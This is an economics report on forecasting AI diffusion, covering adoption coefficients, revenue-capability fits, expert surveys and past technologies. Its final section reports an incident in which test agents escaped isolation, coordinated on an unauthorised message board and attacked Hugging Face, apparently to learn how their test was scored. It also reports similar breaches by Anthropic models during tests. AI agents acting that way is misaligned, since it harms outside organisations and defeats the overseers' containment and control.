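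The condition that AI-driven cyberattacks not destroy much economic value is, as arithmetic, the weakest of the five. If attacks cost 3% of GDP every year, growth falls only in the year the losses begin, because output then grows at its old rate from a lower level. To keep growth down, the losses would have to rise every year as a share of GDP. Attacks might do more harm by frightening firms into disconnecting their AI systems.

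Finally, AI has to make technology itself improve explosively by automating research. But millions of new ideas might not bring a productivity boom if researchers' efficiency was never the bottleneck, according to Economic Innovation Group's *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth*. A short burst of growth may not need explosive technological progress. In the extreme scenario of Korinek and colleagues, growth comes from cheaper tasks and from machines replacing workers, with almost no increase in the stock of ideas. That growth would fade once firms had automated what they could.

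The odds depend heavily on how many conditions are necessary. If each of the five had an independent 70% chance of holding, the chance that all five hold would be 17%. If only three were necessary, it would be 34%. Moll and Imas give no probabilities, but they have bet that American real GDP per person will grow by less than 15% in every year through 2033. The bet is safer than the essay's claim, because if growth were 12% for several years, the claim would be wrong but they would still win the bet.

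### The case for fast diffusion

*The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (Williams, 2026) summarises a view common among people who work on AI and its safety. On this view, AI will automate most AI research within a few years. That will quickly produce systems far more capable than any human, and those systems will transform the world very shortly after they arrive. Only the last claim is about diffusion, and it needs an explanation of why superintelligence would spread faster than electricity, which took decades.

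Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness* that more capable AI could spread faster because it would be easier to adopt. Firms have to build workflows around chatbots to use them well. They would have to do much less of this for a "drop-in remote worker", which would get an email account, access to the firm's software and projects from a manager, as a new hire does. Firms already know how to absorb people who work remotely. Aschenbrenner thought that many firms might still be struggling to integrate weaker models when such a system appeared, so the economic effect could come as a jump. In the notation above, ε would be close to zero up to a threshold and then very large, so slow adoption today would not be evidence against his argument.

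But new hires are usually trustworthy as well as skilled. A firm can give them a password because they mostly stay within their instructions, and it can discipline or sue them if they don't. OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra because it fell short on this kind of trustworthiness. If greater autonomy makes such failures more damaging, the systems most like employees could face the longest trial periods.

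AI might also do the work of integration itself. In AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026), Anton Shenk points out that electrification took 40 years and computerisation 20, but that neither electricity nor steam could fill in compliance forms or speed up regulatory approvals. AI should help more with paperwork and software than with waiting. Suppose a hospital needs ten months to connect a new system's software and write the documentation, and another 14 for trials, negotiations and training. If AI cuts the ten months to one, the project still takes 15 months instead of 24. In Persuasion's *Luis Garicano on the Economics of Artificial Intelligence*, the economist Luis Garicano makes the same point about cancer drugs, which have to go through years of clinical trials however fast AI invents them.

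Aschenbrenner and the AI Futures Project also expect competition to speed up adoption. A firm that waits while its rivals cut costs may not survive, and governments face similar pressure from rival states. In the model of Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, stronger competition and more productive AI can both increase excess automation, so firms adopt a better system more widely even when they would collectively prefer restraint. They cite the payments company Block, which cut nearly half of its 10,000 staff in February 2026 and said AI had made many roles unnecessary. In the first nine months of 2026, employers cited AI for about a fifth of announced American job cuts, more than for any other reason.

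Layoff announcements are poor evidence of what AI has replaced, because blaming AI sounds better to investors than admitting to overhiring. Competition is also weak in much of the economy. A public hospital, for example, won't have to close if one in the next city has better software. Even among private firms, ideas have been spreading more slowly from the most productive firms to the rest, according to research by Ufuk Akcigit and Sina Ates that Economic Innovation Group cites.

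### What the forecasters disagree about

Economist Tom Cunningham's *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (2025) lists estimates of how much AI will add to yearly growth, from Acemoglu's 0.07 percentage points to 30 points in Epoch AI's GATE model. Cunningham attributes most of the difference between them to how capable the forecasters expect AI to become. If he is right, much of the disagreement about diffusion comes from different expectations about capability.

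By a rough calculation from Acemoglu's formula, his ten-year productivity gain would rise from 0.66% to 2.9%, or about 0.3 points a year, if firms automated all the tasks that AI could affect instead of the 23% he assumes. Cunningham's list also includes a scenario by Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh in which AI can do everything within 20 years and growth reaches about 18% a year. On a log scale, automating all the tasks in Acemoglu's model would close only about a quarter of the gap between his forecast and that scenario, and the rest comes from assuming a different kind of AI.

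Diffusion matters more in comparisons among the cautious forecasts, but several of these are less independent than they look. The International Monetary Fund's estimate for Europe and the Penn Wharton Budget Model's for the United States both reuse Acemoglu's 23%. The IMF also estimates that regulation could reduce Europe's gains by over 30%, though those gains are only about 1% over five years.

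Shenk traces the disagreement to three questions: whether AI's present weaknesses are temporary, whether institutions will limit its use, and whether AI can automate innovation. Two of these are mostly about capability, so his account is closer to Cunningham's than it first appears. He understates the gap between the extremes, Acemoglu and Korinek. He calls it 25-fold, but he is comparing Acemoglu's ten-year total (0.71%, from an earlier version of the paper) with Korinek's yearly rate of 18%. The yearly rates differ about 250-fold.

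His evidence that forecasters disagree about how fast institutions adapt is also weak. He contrasts Goldman Sachs, which projects an extra 1.5 points of productivity growth a year, with the OECD, whose models barely reach 0.5. According to Cunningham's summaries, Goldman's figure covers the ten years after businesses have widely adopted AI, while the OECD's covers the next ten years. Goldman's figure is also for labour productivity, for which the OECD's range is 0.4–0.9. The two could have produced these numbers even if they agreed completely about how slowly institutions adapt.

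A better test is to compare people's growth forecasts for the same level of AI capability. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* asked economists, AI experts and superforecasters (people with excellent forecasting records) about growth under slow, moderate and rapid AI progress. Economists gave the rapid scenario a 14% chance. Klement's *How fast is AI going to develop?* reports that the groups had rather similar views on capability, and that only the AI industry insiders expected growth above 4% a year under rapid progress. An economist who became certain of rapid progress would therefore still be far from forecasting 15% growth. So the groups still disagree about what happens after the capability exists, which Cunningham's explanation doesn't cover. Part of this disagreement may be due to wording, since the insiders could have imagined much more capable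 AI than the scenario described.

AI researchers seem to have become more optimistic about that later stage. In the surveys that Sarma and colleagues review, the median date for machines that outperform people at every task moved 13 years closer between 2022 and 2023, while the date for the full automation of labour moved 48 years closer. The gap between the two dates shrank from 104 years to 69, which suggests that researchers don't think the lag is fixed. But different wordings of the same question can shift the answers by 10 to 15 years, and the 2023 median date for full automation, 2116, is so far away that it is only a guess.

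Asterisk's *Why can't technologists and economists agree on AI?* (2026) suggests that the camps may also stay apart, despite an incentive to find common ground, because they start with different beliefs. Suppose one person begins with a 1% chance of explosive growth and another with 20%, and both agree that new evidence is five times as likely if explosive growth is coming. The first ends up at 5% and the second at 56%. Arguing about the evidence won't bring them much closer. There is a good reason to start low, since American output per person has grown about 2% a year for 150 years, but also a good reason to start high, since no earlier technology could do research.

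The time frame also matters, since many of those who disagree about 2035 could agree about 2060. Jones (2026), in *AI与我们的经济未来*, a Chinese translation of *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, considers both an acceleration and "normal technology" possible within 25 to 30 years, and expects something in between. (He has worked for Anthropic since the end of June 2026, after finishing the paper.) Moll and Imas decline to argue about 2080.

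### Revenue, adoption and programming

AI developers' revenue looks like the best evidence that AI is spreading quickly. In Excess Returns' *Full Transcript*, a podcast interview, the analyst Azeem Azhar estimates that the industry's revenue was running at $175 billion a year in June 2026. He had expected growth to slow, but it was about as fast in the summer as in December. It was also about three times as fast as in earlier waves such as mobile and cloud computing. Over roughly the same period, the share of American firms using AI rose by only a few percentage points.

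The adoption and revenue figures are consistent if existing customers are spending far more. At the software company that He and colleagues studied, spending on Claude Code per developer rose twentyfold in nine months, and a survey would have counted the company as one adopter throughout. Revenue is therefore evidence of deeper use, which the adoption figures miss. But customers can pay for things that don't help them. In McKinsey's *Growth favors the bold*, only 37% of respondents attribute any effect on operating profit to AI. The $175 billion is also roughly 0.15% of world output, and even if customers gained five times what they paid, the gain would be less than 1%.

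Programming is the clearest case of deep use. Executives use AI for about an hour and a half a week, while some programmers hardly write code without it. Both groups can buy the same models, so α must depend on the type of work as well as on capability. A programmer can run code to see whether it works, which a lawyer can't do with a contract. Programmers can also undo a change that fails, usually without asking a regulator.

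Supporters of fast diffusion can reply that AI has simply reached programming first. Developers built agents for it before they built them for other office work, and the gains for Claude Code users rose sharply when a better model came out, as one would expect if ε is positive. To tell which explanation is right, researchers could compare office tasks outside programming whose answers are easy to check, such as matching invoices to payments, with tasks whose answers aren't, such as deciding whom to hire. If AI spreads quickly through both, programming was just early. If it spreads quickly only through the first kind, programming is ahead because its results are easy to check, and better models will not be enough to spread AI quickly through the rest of office work.

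Heavy use of AI has not yet led to mass replacement of workers. Garicano calls AI's coding work "spectacular" but saw no big drop in the number of programmers, translators or customer service agents. Job losses among beginners can be missed in averages, though. Fortune (2026) reports that Erik Brynjolfsson found AI was disproportionately hurting workers aged 22 to 25 in jobs highly exposed to AI.

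Brynjolfsson also thinks the productivity gains have begun. He estimates that American productivity grew by about 2.7% in 2025, nearly double its average of 1.4% over the previous decade, and reads this as the start of a "harvest phase" after years of investment. He cautions that confirming a trend will take several more periods of strong growth. AI probably explains little of the increase so far. Under the lowest gain per task that Korinek and colleagues assume, AI had raised overall productivity by a total of about 0.25% by mid-2026, which is about a fifth of the extra 1.3 points of growth in 2025 alone. Either something else drove most of the increase, or people get much more from AI than the trials suggest.

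Optimistic forecasts of AI capability have been much more accurate than forecasts of transformation. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored predictions against 18 months of progress and found that nearly everyone except the leaders of AI companies had predicted progress that was too slow. Hanania, in *AI Is Looking More and More Like a Normal Technology*, accepts that the optimists were right about capability but is puzzled to see neither the growth nor the job losses that were supposed to follow. If capability exceeded expectations and its effects did not, α has been lower than many people assumed. This is only modest evidence for the slow view, because an S-curve with a long delay looks the same in its early years.

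### What each side should see by 2028

The next table shows what each view implies for the end of 2028. The first row uses logistic curves drawn through the adoption values that Korinek and colleagues assume for mid-2026 and the start of 2030. Their modest scenario represents a low α, and their other two represent a rising α. Shenk proposes the research indicators and the focus on health care. The remaining rows apply the arguments above.

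| Measure | If α stays low | If α rises with capability |
|---|---|---|
| Share of suitable work on which people use AI (about 10% in mid-2026) | About 17% | 29–42% |
| Lag between a task becoming feasible and half of firms using AI for it | No shorter for recent tasks than for those of 2023 | Clearly shorter, even where answers are hard to check |
| Use in health care | Levels off where licensing and liability bind | Accelerates despite them |
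| American productivity growth | Back towards 1.4% a year | Stays near 2.7% or rises |
| Research | No change in patents per dollar spent | More patents per dollar, and less time to a first filing |

The first two rows are the most informative, but statistical agencies don't yet measure either of them well. The share of firms that use AI at all is a weaker test, because Narayanan and Kapoor could accept near-universal adoption if most of it were shallow. GDP growth is weaker still, because 3% in 2028 would not contradict any of these views. Moll and Imas's 4–5% is a baseline for 10 to 15 years, and even the extreme scenario reaches 15% only in 2030.

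Low use in 2028 would count against fast diffusion only if the systems had arrived by then. Sarma and colleagues suggest using AI that completes software projects lasting several weeks without human help as the marker. If such systems have been on sale for a year at a reasonable price and people still use AI for only 17% of suitable work, that will suggest Aschenbrenner's drop-in worker needs a good deal of reorganisation. If nobody has built them, low use will be evidence about capability but will provide very little evidence about α.

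## How the translation could be calibrated

To estimate α, a researcher divides a measured effect P by a measured level of capability S. Data can fix only the product of α and S, because for any number k

P = α · S = (α/k) · (kS)

α has a value only after someone has chosen a scale for capability and a scale for the effect. If one researcher scores capability from 0 to 1 and another scores the same systems from 0 to 2, the second will get half the α from the same facts. Statisticians call such a quantity "not identified", meaning that more data of the same kind would never settle its value.

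Kim's model supplies the first scale, on which 1 is the technology's ceiling. If the technology curve starts at the release of ChatGPT, it had reached about 0.98 by the end of July 2026. Almost anything that has been surveyed could serve as the effect. The next table gives four values of α, each a published figure divided by the height of the curve at the time. These values were calculated for this report and are not Kim's.

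| What counts as the effect | Published figure | Implied α |
|---|---|---|
| American firms that use AI in any business function (Census Bureau, July 2026) | 22% | 0.23 |
| Respondents whose organisations regularly use AI (McKinsey, May–June 2026) | Nearly 90% | About 0.9 |
| Executives' working hours spent using AI (Yotzov and colleagues, winter 2025–26) | Under 4% | About 0.04 |
| American work on which people use AI (Korinek and colleagues, mid-2026) | 1.4% | 0.014 |

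The largest value is more than 60 times the smallest, although the sources don't contradict one another. A government that used Kim's model to choose between an earlier law and a faster rollout would make a different choice with the value in the first row than with the value in the second.

α can fall outside its permitted range if the two scales don't match. Korinek and colleagues estimate that AI affected 14% of tasks in mid-2026. If S is 14%, the Census share implies an α of 1.6, because a firm counts as a user if it uses AI for anything.

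Kim's curve is also a poor choice for calibration because it has almost reached its ceiling, so any further growth in use must show up as a rise in α. By early October the Census share was 24.6% and the implied α was 0.25, about a ninth higher than ten weeks before.

### What a hidden quantity can still reveal

Some estimates survive an unknown parameter. METR (2026) wanted to know how much AI speeds up Anthropic's researchers, and could observe only that contributors produced about eight times as much code as before. That isn't the same as coding eight times as fast, since people write more code when it becomes cheap. METR connects the quantities with two equations:

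U = [βg^(σ−1) + (1 − β)]^(1/(σ−1))

M = g^σ / U^(σ−1)

M is the observed rise in code output, g is the speed-up per hour of coding, and U is the researcher's overall speed-up. β is the share of time that went to coding before AI, and σ measures how readily researchers substitute code for their other work. Nobody knows σ. Setting M to 8 and β to one half (an invented value) gives these results:

| Assumed σ | Coding speed-up (g) | Overall speed-up (U) |
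|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23 | 2.7 |
| 1 | 8 | 2.8 |
| 2 | 4.8 | 2.9 |

The code count narrows the overall speed-up, U, to between 2.7 and 2.9 but barely constrains the coding speed-up, g, so it makes sense to calibrate U rather than g. The estimate of U still depends on β, and falls to about 1.9 if β is 0.3. It also depends on how much of the new code is useful. If half of it is padding, M falls to 4 and U to 2.

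### Revenue per point of capability

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group best known for its *AI 2027* scenario of very fast progress, has calibrated a link between capability and money. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, wanted to forecast when the leading AI company would rather lose its human programmers than its AI tools. One of their methods extrapolates the leading developer's annualised revenue, which is recent revenue scaled up to a full year. They found that it had grown tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). If E is the best ECI score, and R₀ is revenue at some starting score E₀, then

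R = R₀ · 10^((E − E₀)/15)

Revenue doubles with each gain of about 4.5 points (15 × log₁₀ 2). At 15 points a year, which the AI Futures Project uses as the current rate, revenue would double about every three and a half months.

This has two advantages over α. Revenue is in dollars, so nobody has to define full social impact. The formula also uses only differences in the ECI, so the index's arbitrary zero point doesn't affect the result.

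Whether revenue grows faster or slower than capability can depend on the capability scale chosen. The usual measure is an elasticity, here the logarithm of revenue growth divided by the logarithm of capability growth. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) puts the current doubling time of the time horizon at 4 months (Kokotajlo) or 4.5 months (Lifland). A doubling time of 4 months means eightfold growth in a year, compared with about fivefold for training compute.

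| Yearly growth in revenue | Elasticity against time horizon | Elasticity against training compute |
|---|---|---|
| Tenfold (the fit, at 15 ECI points a year) | 1.11 | 1.43 |
| Sixfold (middle of the project's range for current growth) | 0.86 | 1.11 |
| About threefold (OpenAI, August 2025 to August 2026) | 0.54 | 0.70 |

α rises with capability if the elasticity is above 1 and falls if it is below 1. In the middle row, α falls under one capability measure and rises under the other, even though the revenue and the models are the same. The ECI can't be used to determine whether α rises or falls, because its zero is arbitrary and percentage changes in it are therefore meaningless.

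The middle row comes from the forecasters' own doubts. Anthropic's revenue had grown about tenfold a year for several years, but they expected growth to slow soon and used five- to sevenfold as their median for current growth. The AI Futures Project also warns that the method ignores other things that affect revenue, such as profit margins and the share of computing power a company uses to serve customers. Even if those stayed constant, revenue might not be an exponential function of the ECI.

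The effect of capability is also hard to separate from the effect of time. Epoch AI found that the best ECI score has risen in nearly a straight line since September 2024, so anything that grows exponentially with the ECI also grows exponentially with time. The fit would look just as good if better models had contributed nothing after 2024 and customers had just kept discovering the product. In *An update on AI's most important number*, You and Bye (2026) call the two causes progress and diffusion. They think both mattered, and that revenue would keep growing for a while if models stopped improving. Separating the causes would take a period in which capability stalled or jumped, or a group of customers who couldn't get the newer models.

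### Which company, and how long a lag

The leading developer's revenue also reflects both market growth and changes in who leads the market. You and Bye report that OpenAI's annualized revenue rose from $13 billion in August 2025 to over $40 billion a year later. The best ECI score rose from 150 to 162.5 in that time, or about 26 points for each tenfold rise in OpenAI's revenue. Anthropic's annualized revenue grew from $1 billion at the start of 2025 to a reported $65 billion at the end of July 2026, which gives about 11 points per tenfold rise. Some of Anthropic's growth came from overtaking OpenAI. The companies also count sales through cloud platforms differently. Anthropic counts the full price the customer pays, while OpenAI counts only its own share.

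Adding the two companies' revenue together removes most of the effect of customers switching between them. Their combined revenue was $2.1 billion at the start of 2024, $6.5 billion a year later, $30 billion at the start of 2026 and $105 billion by August. The next table shows how many ECI points corresponded to each tenfold rise in combined revenue, first using the best model available on the date of the revenue figure and then the best model available a month earlier.

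| Period | Points per tenfold rise, no lag | Points per tenfold rise, one-month lag |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 34 | 21 |
| 2025 | 19 | 25 |
| January to August 2026 | 14 | 17 |

Revenue seems to have become steadily more responsive to capability if no lag is assumed, but that steady trend disappears with a lag of one month. The difference comes from two releases, OpenAI's o1 in December 2024 and GPT-5.2 Pro in December 2025, which raised the index but can't have earned much by New Year. A month is surely too short a lag for large firms, which take longer than that to sign a contract. Over the whole period, the two companies needed about 21 index points per tenfold rise in revenue, compared with 15 in the project's fit for the leader. Extrapolating 30 more points would multiply revenue by 27 at the first rate and by 100 at the second.

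### The forecast that failed in three months

In November the AI Futures Project revised its forecasts sharply. METR had just estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as it had historically, and guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, take this to mean that AI had sped up progress by a factor of 1.7. The probability of a speed-up that large by November was less than 4% in even the most aggressive version of their August model.

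They infer that each ECI point must recently have been multiplying AI's benefit to research by a larger factor than before. If that is right, a slope fitted to last year's data is too shallow for this year's. The assumption that each ECI point always multiplies effects by the same factor therefore did badly on research speed, the one outcome the group checked. This doesn't directly test the revenue fit, because revenue is a different outcome and the November list of forecasting methods doesn't include revenue extrapolation.

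How wrong the August model was depends on METR's estimate of the total acceleration, which is uncertain. METR would not have been surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3, and at the low end the model would have been much less wrong. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, and that the company then redacted the most important evidence as proprietary. Outsiders therefore can't rerun the calculation. Zvi, in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, agrees with the direction of the revision but worries that some people have gone too far. He puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 below 50%, while the project considers it likely.

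In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam objects to the capability axis itself, arguing that benchmarks favour tasks with a clear right answer, while real work is messier. On research tasks inside OpenAI, the length of task that AI completes 80% of the time grew far more slowly from June to October than extrapolations of METR's chart suggest. Staff choose which tasks to give AI, so a change in the mix of tasks could explain part of the slower growth.

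Accepting his scale would count some of the friction in S instead of α, but it would not make AI's effects any smaller. If capability on real work had only doubled in a year while revenue grew tenfold, the elasticity would be 3.3 instead of 1.1, and the same revenue growth would suggest an extraordinarily permeable society.

### Observed exposure

Anthropic's *Labor market impacts of AI* (March 2026), by Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory, comes closer to measuring α directly. It compares the tasks people do with AI to the tasks they could do with it, so the ratio has no units.

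Anthropic estimates possible uses from 2023 ratings of which tasks a language model, alone or with added software, could help people finish in half the time or less. It estimates actual uses by matching records of Claude conversations to the same list of tasks. It counts only work-related use, and gives more weight to use that automates a task than to use that assists a person. It then averages the result over the tasks in an occupation and calls this average observed exposure. In computer and mathematical occupations, language models could in principle speed up 94% of tasks, and observed exposure was 33%. Dividing observed exposure by the share of tasks that could be sped up gives about 0.35.

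Putting 0.35 into Kim's equation would be a mistake. The numerator is a weighted score, not a plain share of tasks. A task also counts as covered once it appears often enough in Claude's records, even if most people in the occupation still do it by hand, so the measure is closer to breadth of use than to depth.

The records cover one company's users, who include many programmers. If accountants mostly use ChatGPT, or an assistant that comes with their spreadsheet, the measure will be too low for accounting, and the gap between accounting and programming will look wider than it is. Pooling records from several developers would fix much of this, though developers guard such data closely. More records won't fix the problem with the 2023 ratings. Models can do more now, so the true denominator has grown, and dividing new use by old potential makes α look too high. New ratings each year would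 turn the ratio into a series that people could track.

### Asking forecasters for the mapping

AI that doesn't exist yet has no usage records, but researchers can ask people what they think it would do. A March 2026 study by the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, the Forecasting Research Institute and academic co-authors described three levels that AI might reach by the end of 2030.

- **Slow:** AI can do half of the freelance software jobs that would take an experienced person a day.
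- **Moderate:** AI can do almost all such jobs that would take five days, and robotaxis can drive anywhere people can.
- **Rapid:** AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks, and collapses years of research into months or days.

An ability counts only if AI can do the work as cheaply and reliably as people do today. The instructions reminded respondents that the scenarios describe capability, and that regulation or the work of integrating AI could still delay use. The final sample had 69 economists, 27 people from AI companies, 25 AI policy researchers, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public, and the survey took them eight hours on average. Economists gave the slow scenario a 39% chance, the moderate one 47% and the rapid one 14%.

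The table gives median forecasts for the United States, first with everything considered and then assuming rapid progress. "AI experts" combines the company and policy groups. The participation rate is the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one, and it was 62.6% in January 2025.

| Group | GDP growth per year, 2025–29 | The same, if rapid | GDP growth per year, 2045–49 | The same, if rapid | Participation, 2050 | The same, if rapid |
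|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% | 58.3% | 55.0% |
| AI experts | 2.5% | 3.7% | 3.0% | 5.3% | 60.0% | 54.0% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 3.7% | 2.5% | 4.0% | 58.2% | 54.6% |
| General public | 2.4% | 3.5% | 2.8% | 4.5% | 60.0% | 57.7% |

Forecasts of GDP growth for the moderate scenario fall between those for the slow and rapid scenarios. If progress is rapid, productivity growth would roughly double by 2030, to about 2% a year. Economists expect labor force participation in 2050 to be 59.2% in the slow scenario and 55.0% in the rapid one, a difference of around 10 million workers.

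These answers map capability onto effects, as α is supposed to do, but they record only beliefs about that mapping. When economists explained why such capable AI would add so little growth, they most often pointed to the decades that electricity, cars and personal computers took to raise productivity. Their forecasts are therefore partly based on the historical record, so agreement between the two is not extra confirmation of either.

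The first pair of growth columns is also weaker evidence about the mapping than it seems. AI reaches the described level only by the end of 2030, while the growth figures average the years 2025 to 2029, so most of that growth would happen before the rapid scenario's systems existed. Only one scenario can come true, so in 2031 researchers will be able to score the forecasts for that scenario but not test the difference between scenarios, which is the slope of the mapping. The study cautions that a world with rapid AI would probably differ from a slow one in other ways too, so the difference between scenarios doesn't isolate AI's effect.

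The researchers invited 4,866 experts, and about 3% completed the survey. Reweighting the economists by experience and region changed the results little, but weighting can't correct for whatever makes someone willing to spend a working day on forecasts.

The spread of the economists' answers is more informative than the medians. Pooling their uncertainty gives a range for growth by 2030 of 0.7% to 4.6% all things considered, and 1.2% to 6.4% under rapid progress. The study also found that most of the disagreement about long-run outcomes came from different beliefs about what highly capable AI would do to the economy. Beliefs about how fast AI would improve accounted for less, contrary to what Cunningham had argued. Even economists who assume the same AI capabilities therefore disagree about how those capabilities would translate into economic effects.

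### Past technologies

Past technologies have complete adoption curves, which AI doesn't have yet, but a forecaster has to choose which curve to use. Radial tyres spread through American cars about three times as fast as air conditioning did, so that choice determines much of the forecast before the forecaster looks at any data on AI.

The size of AI's effect is no easier to estimate from past technologies. The spread of information technology arguably added 0.65 percentage points a year to American productivity growth in the late 1990s. The economists in the Forecasting Research Institute's study expect an acceleration about half as large by 2030 and about as large by 2050. This comparison helps check whether a forecast is extreme by past standards, but it can't show whether AI's effect will be similar in size to those of past technologies.

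A forecaster could start with the range of lags across a whole group of past technologies with something in common, such as tools that firms bought for office work, and then narrow that range with data on AI. This seems more defensible than relying on electricity alone because it was important.

### Comparing countries

Countries offer something that history can't, which is different societies facing the same AI at the same time. If two countries have access to the same models, S is equal in both, and

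α₁ / α₂ = P₁ / P₂

Comparing two countries cancels out the capability scale. Claude use per working-age person was about 23 times as high in Singapore as in Nigeria, so Singapore's α for this outcome was also about 23 times Nigeria's, regardless of how capability is measured. However, the comparison doesn't establish the level of either α or what happens when models improve.

Differences between countries could change how much AI affects them. Singapore, for example, is richer than most countries, has better internet connections and employs a larger share of its workers at desks. *The Global Impact of AI* (Cerutti and colleagues, 2025), an International Monetary Fund working paper, considers how exposed a country's industries are to AI, how prepared the country is to use it, and how much access it has to the necessary data and chips. It measures preparedness with the IMF's own index, which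 scores countries on factors such as digital infrastructure, skills and regulation. In the paper's model of the world economy, AI could raise growth more than twice as much in advanced economies as in low-income ones. Better preparedness and access narrow this gap but don't close it.

That division is better than a single α, because a country with poor access needs different policies from one with few exposed jobs. But the model takes the scores as inputs and assumes how productivity depends on them, so someone still has to test whether a country that gains ten points of preparedness gets the predicted benefit. Rich countries score well on nearly everything, which makes it hard to separate the effect of preparedness from that of income. Following the same countries for several years would help, because a country's income changes slowly while its internet access or its rules on AI can change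 in a year.

### Sudden interruptions

The cleanest evidence comes from events that change people's access to AI for reasons unrelated to their work. For example, Italy's data-protection authority led OpenAI to block ChatGPT there for about four weeks in the spring of 2023. The economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky compared programmers in Italy with programmers elsewhere in Europe. In their first study, of about 8,000 GitHub users, Italians' output fell by around half for two working days and then recovered, while use of tools for getting around the block rose. In a later study of over 36,000 users, less experienced programmers briefly produced more and better code without ChatGPT, and experienced ones became less productive at routine tasks.

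The same event gave a large loss in one sample and a gain for some people in another. Estimates from short interruptions are noisy. They also don't measure the long-run effects a forecast needs, because people who lose a tool for a month don't reorganise their work the way people who never had it would, and firms that have just gained a tool haven't reorganised yet.

The June 2026 shutdown of Fable 5 would make a better experiment for today's systems. Firms that relied on it lost access for nineteen days, while firms that used OpenAI's models kept theirs. Comparing the two groups before, during and after the shutdown would show how much output depended on one model when others were available. This would be a lower limit on what those firms get from AI as a whole, since many of them presumably switched to another model.

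### A minimum procedure

None of these methods gives a number that works for every purpose, but a modest calibration is possible if the researcher makes the choices in advance. The first choice is the outcome, which has to be one measurable thing in one sector, such as the share of home insurance claims for which a machine writes the first draft. "AI's effect on insurance" would be too broad, because anyone could later pick the figure that suits them.

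Capability should then be measured on the same work. For the insurer, the benchmark would be how often assessors accept a draft without changes, at a cost per draft low enough to make the drafts worth buying. A general index like the ECI is a fallback for sectors where nobody has built such a test.

The researcher should choose the lag before estimating the relationship, or at least commit to a short list of lags with a reason for each, since changing the lag by a single month was enough to change the revenue results. They then estimate the relationship on one period, say 2026 and 2027, and publish a forecast for 2028. The capability measure has added nothing unless that forecast is more accurate than a simple rule that ignores capability, such as extending the recent trend in a straight line.

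The Census figures allow a small test. Calibrating α on the November 2025 result (17.3%) with Kim's curve gives 0.18, which predicts that 18.1% of firms would be using AI in early October 2026. Recalibrating in July raises the prediction to 22.1%, almost the same as assuming no change after July. A straight line through the November and July results gives a little over 23%. The actual share was 24.6%. This one observation is enough to reject a constant α on Kim's curve, though not to choose the best of several good models.

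The trial also shows that rewording a question can break such a series, since results after the Bureau's October rewording need a new baseline. Anyone who plans to test a forecast in 2028 should save the question's exact wording now and be ready to discard the test if the wording changes.

### Social pressure as a separate outcome

Use, revenue and output are all easier to count than the pressure on institutions, but the AI Futures Project's experience suggests that none of them can stand in for it. In August the group graded *AI 2027* against events and judged that reality was moving at roughly 70–90% of the scenario's speed. The scenario's biggest error was on public salience, meaning how much AI is on people's minds. It had predicted a rise, but the survey that the group used to track salience showed none.

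The forecasters themselves doubt the survey, because AI seemed to them much more prominent than a year before, and they wonder whether they should have picked a better measure. Either possibility is a problem for using a single coefficient. If the survey is right, capability advanced nearly on schedule while public attention didn't change, so the α for attention was close to zero in a year when the two leading companies' revenue more than tripled. If the survey is wrong, even people who think about this full-time chose an outcome they couldn't measure.

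Surveys can miss a real change in public concern about AI. When a poll asks for the most important problem facing the country, people have to choose between AI and problems like prices, wars and immigration, so worry about AI can double while the share of people who name it stays at 1%. Asking people how worried they are about AI would avoid that, but worried people don't necessarily do anything that an institution has to respond to.

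Records of demands on institutions come closer to the definition of social pressure. One such record is the number of American data-centre projects that local opposition blocked or delayed, which ran at about four times its 2025 rate in the first quarter of 2026. This number should be measured as a share of proposed projects, because it can rise simply when companies propose more. An insurance regulator could track what share of the complaints and requests for guidance it receives mention AI, and a legislature could do the same with bills and hearings. Each of these measures would have its own α and lag, and quite possibly a different cause.

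## What a single factor leaves out

Some effects of AI occur when it has very few users, or none. Giving each outcome its own α and lag does not account for them, because AI's effect on people is still assumed to be proportional to how much they have adopted it.

### Effects without adoption

Hugging Face runs a website where developers share AI models and data. Between 11 and 13 July 2026 an intruder broke into its systems. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and four days later OpenAI found that its own AI agents had probably carried it out. OpenAI had been running about 1,200 agents in a test of hacking ability and had meant to keep them isolated. METR, which investigated the incident, reported in August that the agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. METR judged that they attacked mainly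 to find out how the test was scored.

These agents had no customers, so if α is the share of firms that use a system, both α and αS were zero. Yet Hugging Face had a real breach to deal with, and in September a US senator opened an investigation. Release decisions offered no protection, because they control who gets a finished system, and the developer already has it. The risk depended on how many agents OpenAI ran and how well it contained them. At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed similar incidents, in which its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests.

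Developers also get useful work out of models that nobody else can use. In October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts from a model it had not released, and warned that the results without machine-checked proofs could contain errors. Mathematicians have to deal with those manuscripts even if they never use the model.

AI research is a more important case. The AI Futures Project inferred that AI had sped up progress at Anthropic by a factor of 1.7. At that pace, a year's progress takes about seven months, so everyone else encounters the next generation of models five months sooner. An adoption survey would count Anthropic as one firm among millions. Epoch AI also notes that leading developers don't always release their most capable models, which makes it hard to know how capable the best systems are.

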